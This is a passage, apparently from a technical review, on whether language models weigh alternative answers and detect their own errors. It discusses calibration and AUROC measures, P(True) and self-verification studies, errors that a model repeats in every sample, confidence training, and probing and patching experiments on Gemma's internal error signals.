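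Rao and colleagues write that doctors keep several possibilities open while models "collapse prematurely" onto one. Their results don't establish this, because they did not test any doctors, and a model could fail a question by listing too many possibilities as well as too few. Lee found that models can divide probability among several answers when asked. In one condition, they gave a percentage for each of three possible writers instead of choosing one. Claude Fable 5 ranked the right writer first 99% of the time but gave that writer only 58.8% on average, leaving a substantial share for the other two. The medical study is better evidence that models omit possibilities from their lists at default settings than that they cannot keep more than one possibility open.

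### Alternatives that come after the answer

A model can sometimes produce alternatives easily, but only after it has answered. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT the title question after it answered. The question comes from research on human decision-making, since people also overlook objections to their first judgements. In one experiment Hills describes, the psychologists Herzog and Hertwig asked people to make an estimate, consider how it might be wrong, and then make a second one. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy far more than if people had simply guessed twice.

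One of Hills's examples is a question about "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", a condition of a fictional organ that researchers had invented to test whether models know the limits of their knowledge. The options included "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer", but ChatGPT chose one of the imaginary patients and justified the choice with analogies to real medicine. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Hills also invented a disease to check that ChatGPT had not simply read about the Glianorex, and it recognised that this disease was made up too.

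In another example, ChatGPT explained the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people are less likely to choose anything when they have many options. Its first answer described the evidence in favour but left out a review of 50 experiments that had found an average effect close to zero. When asked the follow-up question, ChatGPT immediately brought up the controversy.

Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results. In these cases the model had relevant knowledge that it didn't use in its first answer. But the follow-up is a leading question, and a model might respond to it by listing doubts about a good answer too. Hills chose examples in which the first answer was biased or incomplete, so they don't show whether the doubts would help anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

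Timing also matters for Argument B, because an objection that the model first produces after its answer is not evidence that it weighed that objection when it chose. The objection may still improve a later judgement. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a model was better at judging one of its answers after seeing several others it had generated.

A hint before the answer can also work. In one condition, Lee added a sentence telling the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student might when writing for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy across the three texts rose from 63% to 84%. Lee did not tell the models who wrote what, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have been able to use this consideration but often failed to do so without the hint. The hint made no detectable difference to the accuracy of Grok 4.5, GPT-4o or DeepSeek V4, which was close to chance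 without it. These models may have lacked the ability altogether, at least for this task.

### Candidates inside the model

Alternatives that a model never writes down may still show up in its activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the activations included patterns that stood for words that could complete the rhyme. If the first line ended in "fright", for example, the candidates might include "night" and "light". Suppressing one candidate and strengthening another changed how the second line ended. Making the same change at other points in the text had no effect.

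This comes close to the definition of considering alternatives, because the rival words are present before the model writes any of them and they affect what it writes. Researchers have since looked for the same thing in other models, with mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three families of openly available models. In all three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and this worked better in larger models. But when they swapped activations between runs to test whether the models used this information, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on it.

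*What's the plan?* reports a much more general effect. Adding a chosen pattern to the activations at the end of the first line, a technique called steering, changed the rhyme across models, including small ones. The methods may explain the difference. Steering shows that a model responds to a signal researchers add, but swapping activations between runs is a better test of whether it relies on the signals it normally produces.

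A model that represents a rhyme in advance may also do little to prepare for it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering changed the rhymes of Alibaba's larger Qwen-3 models, but there was no strong sign that these models built the rest of the line to lead up to the new word. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* describes a simpler case in which some models do prepare. They represent a word such as "accountant" before they write it, which causes them to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, however, even large models seldom planned far ahead.

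A model can have a word ready without weighing it against another. The experiments on "accountant" track a single word that the model is about to use. The couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku involve several candidates, but any of them could be a good rhyme, so the model does not have to reject one as false. *What's the plan?* comes closer to factual questions, because steering could also change the answer to a question, such as "whale", and the words leading up to it. A more direct test could use the invented country whose parliament moves from an inland town to a port. If the model weighs the two places, the move should make its activations represent the port more strongly and the town more weakly before it writes an answer.

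## Whether a model's confidence tracks how often it is right

A model can detect some of its errors without having a better answer. If it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, a user can check the low-confidence answers some other way.

Argument A allows for a check that rejects some top-rated answers, even if the check can use only the ratings that produced them. Those ratings vary from one question to the next. In the invented example, Sydney came first with a probability of 0.48. If the same model gives "Paris" 0.99 when asked for the capital of France, a rule that rejects every answer below 0.5 will accept Paris and reject Sydney, although each was the model's top-rated answer. The rule is more useful the more closely the model's confidence tracks how often it is right.

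### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \rvert,$$

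where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

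Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and reports 80% confidence in every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. But right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence scores can't help identify any of the 20 errors.

Another model might also get 80 right, but assign 99% confidence to every right answer and 70% to every wrong one. Its ECE would be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.148, which is poor, because none of its 70% answers are right. Yet its AUROC would be 1. A user who rejects every answer below 85% confidence would catch all 20 errors and lose no right answers.

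A model can therefore be well calibrated without being able to detect its own errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example of constant confidence to explain why it reports AUROC as well as ECE. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports both measures for the same reason.

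Poor calibration is also easier to fix. Anyone who knows how often the 99%-or-70% model is right at each level can replace its 99% with 100% and its 70% with 0%. Relabelling can't help the model that always gives 80%, because it has only one value to relabel. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026), rescaling the percentages that Llama-3.3-70B gave on questions about tables cut its ECE from 0.315 to 0.029, but its AUROC stayed at 0.518, barely better than guessing.

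### Ways to get a confidence

Token probability is the measure of confidence that requires the least extra computation, because the model already computes it to select each token. For an answer of several tokens, researchers multiply the token probabilities, or average their logarithms so that long answers don't score lower simply for being long.

A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities. But the percentage is generated text, and models tend to give round numbers, as people do. On one task in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the percentages from standard chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

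Agreement among repeated samples is a third source. The researcher asks the same question several times with random sampling and counts how many answers match. At a temperature of 0.5, the invented model would answer "Sydney" about eight times in 15 and "Canberra" about seven, a clear sign that something may be wrong. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

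Finally, a researcher can show the model its answer and ask whether that answer is true. The model's confidence, called P(True), is the probability it assigns to replying "true". P(True) comes from a new run with the answer in the input, so it may depend on internal signals that did not affect which answer the model chose.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) and tested it on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights. These models had been trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. They answered trivia questions, arithmetic problems, mathematical word problems and programming tasks. The researchers then showed a model one of its answers and offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)".

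Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than it improved AUROC. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall.

This shows that a model can sort its own answers, but it is a weak test of Argument A, which strictly covers only greedy answers. The answers here were sampled randomly at temperature 1, so a check could reject some of the wrong ones just by using the original ratings. Later studies include tests on greedy answers.

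In another version of the test, the prompt first listed five of the model's own sampled answers. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model then has to label "James Monroe" true or false. Including the samples improved performance significantly on trivia, arithmetic and other short-answer questions, but helped less with longer mathematical solutions and programs.

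The gain might mean that the model compared Monroe with the other presidents, or that it noticed that Jefferson's name appeared twice. In the second case, this would be another way of measuring agreement. Kadavath and colleagues mention the resemblance to methods based on agreement, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The same paper introduced P(IK), the predicted chance that a model will answer a question correctly, where IK stands for "I know". The researchers generated 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output, to predict the fraction that were right from the question alone. The model trained only on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming tasks and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates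 from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt.

P(IK) could simply reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size, trained on different text, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right, so a small part of the signal is specific to the model. P(IK) also cannot detect an error in a particular answer, because the model makes the prediction before it answers.

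### Why later results disagree

In studies from 2026, models' confidence ranged from tracking their accuracy almost perfectly to not tracking it at all. Michael and colleagues report one of the best results, an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right for five reasoning models. The average for six others was 0.48.

These figures come from a single task, LifeEval. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the real chance. Because a 20-year margin is easier to hit than a one-year margin, a model can do well by recognising an easy question, without finding a fault in its answer. Three of the five reasoning models may also have memorised the tables, since at least half of their responses showed strong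 evidence of specific figures from them.

LifeEval also compares confidence with a probability, while most studies compare it with whether an answer turned out right, and the two comparisons can give very different results. If a model has a 90% chance on 50 of the 100 questions and a 70% chance on the other 50, and states exactly those percentages, it will again get about 80 right. The correlation between its confidence and its real chance of success is 1, and its calibration is perfect. But about five of its "90%" answers will be wrong and about 35 of its "70%" answers will be right, so its AUROC is only 0.66. When the questions in a test are similarly difficult, even confidence that exactly matches the chance of success on each question does not produce a high AUROC.

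The same model's calibration can vary by task. Claude Sonnet 4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 on LifeEval. On another set, the researchers gave the model ready-made answers and told it that they were its own. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, but 52% were correct, for an ECE of 0.45.

Across all the question sets, the 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. In LifeEval, widening the margin from one year to 20 years raised average confidence from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the real chance of being right rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

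#### Questions about tables

P(True) did badly when Voss tested it on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. Its AUROC was 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.57 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini. Voss concludes that P(True) does not work for questions of this kind. On TableBench, a harder set, its AUROC ranged from 0.42 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4o. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

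The way the model is asked about its confidence explains part of this. On the Wikipedia tables, Gemini's P(True) was close to chance, but the percentages it stated along with its answers had an AUROC of 0.81. The model's output therefore contained information about its errors that the follow-up question used for P(True) did not elicit.

Agreement among samples was more dependable, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 on TableBench. Voss also presented each table in four formats, including HTML and CSV, and counted how often the answers matched. This measure had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the Wikipedia questions. A possible reason is that a model asked to check its answer may misread a column the same way again, while a new format gives it a chance to read the column differently.

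#### Misconceptions and weak comparisons

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested self-verification, in which a model checks its predicted answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, self-verification ranked several models' answers substantially better than their average token probability did. It was unreliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. There, smaller models became sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and one DeepSeek model did worse with self-verification than with token probabilities.

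The content of the questions is a plausible cause, since a misconception common in the training text can lead a model both to give a wrong answer and to approve it. The choice of comparison also matters. Phalod also tried summing the log probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of averaging them, and on TruthfulQA the sum was often a better guide to correctness than self-verification. Some reports that self-verification helps may therefore show only that it beats a weak alternative.

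#### Solving and self-evaluation

The most accurate model is not always the best at judging its own answers. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared five models on TruthfulQA, a broad academic test called MMLU, and a set of medical entrance exam questions. The most accurate model did not have the highest AUROC on any of the three. The table shows the results for greedy answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B.

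| Questions | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: AUROC of P(True) | Ministral: accuracy | Ministral: AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 0.71 | 36.5% | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 55.8% | 0.62 | 34.9% | 0.67 |
| Medical | 42.2% | 0.64 | 20.2% | 0.65 |

All six AUROC values are above 0.5. Because these are greedy answers, the results count against the conclusion of Argument A, though most are modest. They do not show that Ministral detects errors as well as GPT-4.1 does, because each model is assessing its own answers and the two make different errors. A small model fails on many questions that are far too hard for it, and those errors may be easy to flag. A stronger model gets more of those questions right, and its remaining errors may be harder to detect.

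Another comparison in the study is relevant to whether selecting an answer amounts to judging it correct. Kapikiran and colleagues had each model generate four candidate answers and then select one from a lettered list. When they used the probability of the selected letter as the confidence, GPT-4.1's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.55 on the three question sets. When they kept the same selected answers but asked a separate yes-or-no question about the quality of each, including whether it was factual, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose to between 0.58 and 0.64. Ministral's AUROC rose more on MMLU and the medical questions but fell on TruthfulQA.

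The probability a model gives its selected answer can be a poor guide to whether that answer is right. Correct candidates that are worded differently can split the probability between them, as the two spellings of Sydney did. If all four candidates are wrong, the model still has to select one, and may give it a high probability. Adding "None of the above" to the list lets the model put that probability elsewhere, and doing so raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons.

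Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, report one of the worst results. They had 13 models, most of them small, write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state a confidence. On average, confidence was only half a percentage point higher for correct choices than for incorrect ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and question set, confidence was lower for correct choices.

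However, "correct" here meant that the choice matched the majority of three AI judges, who were unanimous in only 53% to 75% of cases. If both solutions are right or both are wrong, there may be no better one. A model that can't rank two of its solutions could therefore still be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### More recent models

The largest comparison of recent commercial models is *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026). They asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. For a quarter of the questions, only someone who was there could know the answer, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day.

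The study's main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and better calibration and better discrimination both lower the score. In the 100-answer example, the model whose confidence is always 80% scores 0.16, and the model whose confidence is either 99% or 70% scores 0.098. A person who guesses at random among four options and always says 25% would score 0.1875.

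Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the best calibrated of the 15 models, both scoring 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. According to the paper, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The wide gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite is better evidence that calibration varies between models of the same generation.

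Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). Constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so the model's confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105. Constant confidence at that accuracy would have scored 0.208. Although the two Brier scores were nearly equal, the volunteer's confidence halved the score, while Gemini's reduced it by a little over a quarter. One volunteer can't represent people in general.

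As with LifeEval, some of the separation probably comes from the questions. A model can assign 25% confidence to its answer about the kiosk without examining that answer, because nobody could know the kiosk's colour.

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tried to separate these two things by asking two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a percentage both before and after they answered. The table shows each model's AUROC both times.

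| Model | Questions | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Most of the changes are within the margin of error. The clear exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, where its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance before it answered, but fairly well afterwards. The model may have found errors by looking at its work. It could also have spotted failures without following the mathematics if some solutions were cut off before reaching an answer, since Kale limited every output to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard mathematical problem.

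Kale also sorted 200 wrong responses by type. When a model had made up facts, its average confidence after answering was still 76%, higher than for errors of reasoning or gaps in its knowledge. Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, made little difference to calibration. But the models' confidence was least useful on questions about local events reported in the Marathi press, where they probably had the least training text to draw on. On those questions, the AUROC after answering was only 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude.

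### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can reward calibrated confidence directly. In a method called RLCR, the model answers a question, states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and receives the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest when $c = p$. So the model does best by stating its real chance of being right.

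When Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in this way, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. It had become more like the model that always reports 80% confidence. Its usual percentages were closer to its average accuracy, but it was no better at giving lower percentages to the answers more likely to be wrong. On the harder of two sets of mathematical problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

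Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's habits before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the model has tried and that earned a high reward, so it can do little with a percentage that the model hardly ever states. In their analysis, the push that training gives to a confidence value is

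$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states that value, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward. If "20%" would be the best reply but the model states it once in 1,000 times, the factor of 0.001 nearly cancels the push towards it.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. They generate 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. They choose the examples so that low and high targets appear equally often. The model learns its confidence from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

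With this preparation, five reinforcement learning methods produced lower ECE and higher AUROC across 16 benchmarks, with about the same accuracy as before. An ordinary model's poor discrimination is therefore partly due to what it has learned to say. The results don't show how much the model learned about its own answers and how much about which kinds of question are hard.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

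Sampling a model several times reveals an error only if some of the answers differ. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases in which the answers all agree. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

Checking whether a model's sampled answers agree can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. Such an error gets the highest possible agreement score, so a right answer can at most match it, and right answers that vary between samples score lower. Tan and colleagues tested four models on trivia and science questions using semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting wrong answers that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for these self-consistent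 errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

Among the Qwen and Llama models tested, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve, which makes agreement between samples less useful for finding them. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause.

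Argument A fits these cases better than most. The model strongly favours one wrong answer, and a check based on the same ratings would approve it with high confidence. Token probability had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63 here. P(True) also did worse here than on errors that varied, but its AUROC still reached 0.53 to 0.75. So asking a model about its answer can expose some of the errors it makes every time, but not reliably.

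A different model may be better at catching a model's errors than the model itself. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama is five times the size, so it probably answered some of those questions correctly. But even if it gave a different wrong answer, the disagreement would have been a sign that something needed checking.

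## Whether a model has a signal of error separate from the one that chose the answer

A model can flag an answer like Sydney as doubtful using only the ratings that produced it, because a low rating suggests that the answer may be wrong. Premise 2 of Argument A implies that a check can never do more than this. To test the premise, we need to find out whether a model's judgment of its answer depends on anything besides the ratings that selected it. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people since the 1960s.

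### How people notice their own mistakes

In 1966, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt studied the errors people make when choosing between responses as fast as they can. When asked to correct their errors, people corrected most of them without any external signal that they had made one. The corrections were also faster than ordinary correct responses. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews this work and later experiments like it. In one of them, people corrected an error after 179 milliseconds on average, while a correct response to a new signal took 382 milliseconds. They evidently had information that contradicted their response almost as soon as they made it.

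These errors are slips, in which a person knows the right button but presses the wrong one. Someone who says "Sydney" because they believe it is the capital of Australia makes a different kind of mistake, which is harder to notice. When people made difficult judgements about sounds in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks*, their average confidence in their wrong answers was between "Guess" and "Sure correct".

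People also miss many of their own errors. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* includes an eye-movement task in which people have to look away from a target. They were aware of only about half their errors, but they then looked to the correct place after 93.1% of the errors they hadn't noticed, compared with 63.5% of those they had. So people can correct an error without noticing it, and re-doing a sum, as the person in Argument A does, doesn't guarantee a reliable check.

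### Confidence from one signal or two

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) describes three ways to arrive at confidence in a choice. Suppose a person has to say whether something is moving left or right. The senses supply a noisy number $x$, which averages 1 for rightward movement and −1 for leftward movement. The person answers "right" if $x$ is above 0 and "left" otherwise.

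In a first-order model, confidence comes from the number that made the choice. If the noise has a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and both directions are equally common, the probability that the choice is right is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|x|/\sigma^2}}.$$

This is never below 0.5. The person can be very unsure but cannot conclude that the other answer is more likely, because the same number would then have led them to choose the other answer.

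In a postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice. Suppose the movement is to the left, but $x$ happens to be 0.2 and $\sigma^2$ is 1. The person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.60. If a second sample is −0.9, the combined evidence favours left and the confidence in "right" falls to 0.20, so the person has detected the error.

A second-order model makes a choice using one signal and evaluates it using another, partly independent signal. Fleming and Daw compare this to one person judging another's performance. The judge sees the other person's choice and has some evidence about the movement, but cannot see the evidence behind the choice. In their simulations, the model detects more errors when the second signal is less noisy and less correlated with the first. If the two signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model becomes first-order and detects no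 errors.

A language model is a first-order system if it decodes greedily and checks its answer using only the original scores. It answered Sydney because Sydney had the highest score, so Canberra cannot have scored higher. For an answer of several tokens, greedy decoding guarantees this only at each token, and a different complete answer could still have a higher total probability. Argument A is right about such a system if detecting an error means finding another answer more likely, as Fleming and Daw define it. But the system could still flag answers with low scores.

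To find a separate signal of error, an experiment has to show both that the model sometimes rejects its top-rated answer and that these rejections depend on something other than the ratings.

### A model that rejects some of its own answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, ran this experiment on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose activations researchers can inspect. They asked it 7,227 trivia questions. For each, the model gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only Y or N as a reply. Finally, they showed it the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. They used greedy decoding throughout, so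 random sampling could not explain a better second answer.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It missed most of its errors, but its verdicts were informative. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with a quarter of all its answers. About 82% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.5% overall.

A model could achieve something similar by rejecting answers with low token probabilities. If so, the wrong answers it rejected should have had lower token probabilities than the wrong answers it accepted. The table shows how well three measures separate these two groups for Gemma and for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which went through the same test. The values are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

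| Measure | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.481 | 0.534 |
| Stated confidence | 0.737 | 0.655 |
| Activations just after the answer | 0.958 | 0.917 |

Token probabilities barely predict which errors either model will catch. Stated confidence predicts this much better, even though each model gave it before being asked for a verdict. But across all of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, token probability predicted its verdicts slightly better than stated confidence did (0.750 against 0.703).

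These figures are about predicting the verdict, which could be independent of the ratings simply because it is arbitrary. Another result from the study helps to rule this out. Across all the questions, token probability alone predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668. When Kumaran and colleagues added whether the answer was right, the AUROC rose to 0.766. Gemma had no answer key, so its verdicts must have reflected some information about correctness that the average token probability leaves out. This counts directly against premise 2, although the average also leaves out other information in the ratings, such as how close the runner-up came.

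Gemma's stated confidence, the separate signal, was no better than token probability at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.74 versus 0.76). But the two signals can disagree, which is what matters for Argument A.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it answered again, and Qwen's rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from an internal signal, because the first prompt forbade reasoning but the last one did not, and the second answers often contained some. Gemma also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed, so the final question prompted some changes on its own. Still, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, which is a strong sign that the verdict affected whether it changed its answer.

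### What the activations contain before the verdict

The last row of the table comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's 5,376 activations at one layer, at the line break just after the answer. The probe learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers, and turns the total into a probability that Gemma will reply Y. The researchers tested it on questions they hadn't used to train it.

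They chose the line break because, in these models, the activations at a token never depend on the text after it. At the line break, Gemma has processed the question and the answer, but not the request to verify the answer. The probe's high score means the verdict was largely settled before the model reached that request. A probe on an early word of the question did not help predict the verdict, and the wording and length of the question and answer predicted it only slightly better than chance.

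When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The probe of its activations weakly predicted which changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.614. Neither Gemma's stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted this.

A probe shows only a correlation, so the information it finds in the activations may have no effect on what the model writes. Activation patching tests for an effect by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the answer's tokens with averages taken from other questions, which removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging. Gemma's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by a statistic called d′ that is 0 when there is no ability, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then repeated the damaged run with activations from an undamaged run pasted in at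 a single token and a single layer. Pasting them in at the line break, about halfway through the layers, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

Pasting in the activations at the next token restored nothing, even though a probe could predict the verdict from that token too. Probes alone would not have shown that, of the two positions, only the activations at the line break affected the verdict.

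The researchers also did the reverse by replacing activations with an average in an otherwise normal run. Replacing them at the line break had no effect on error detection. Replacing them at the last token of the answer severely impaired it in the earlier layers, and at some middle layers replacing both impaired it more than replacing the answer token alone. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the answer token replaced and 0.31 with both. So the line break can supply the information the verdict needs, but the model can usually get the same information from the answer token.

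Another explanation for the patching result is that the restored activations might only pass the answer to later layers, where the model evaluates it. In that case, the line break would hold a copy of "Sydney" but no evaluation of it.

### Where stated confidence comes from

An earlier paper by the same group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), addressed this problem for stated confidence, though not for yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers took the activations at the line break from a question on which Gemma had stated low confidence and put them into a run on a different question, where its confidence was high. Its stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Control swaps between two questions with similar confidence also brought in activations from an unrelated answer, but they caused much less change. A copied answer would not explain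 why confidence moved toward that of the question the activations came from, so the line break seems to hold something like an assessment.

The paper's main question is whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it, or forms an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later. To separate the two, the researchers used a short prompt and blocked the last token before the confidence rating from drawing on particular parts of the text. Blocking access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking access to an irrelevant token did. Blocking access to the line break after the answer changed it in about 21%. This favours retrieval of an earlier assessment, but most ratings stayed the same, so the line break cannot be the only route to the rating.

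The researchers also changed the activations at the token just before the answer, which determine the answer's first token. These changes had no detectable effect on stated confidence, though they should have if it were a readout of the signal that chose the answer. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%, leaving more than half unexplained.

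Most of these results also held for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-weight model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Disrupting the line break alone made little difference in this model, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to further copies of the information in the reasoning trace.

Both papers describe their results as second-order confidence. Their experiments rule out a purely first-order account, but Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model can also detect errors, so a model that kept processing the question after answering might produce the same results. Either explanation undermines Argument A, because premise 2 fails if the check has useful information that the original ratings did not include.

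### Recall and recognition

A model could hold information about an answer that it did not use to produce the answer, even though it produces and assesses the answer with the same weights and is told nothing new in between. Kumaran and colleagues suggest an analogy with human memory. A person who can't recall a name can often recognise it when someone else says it, or reject a wrong suggestion. Recall requires producing the name from a cue, while recognition requires judging whether a given name fits.

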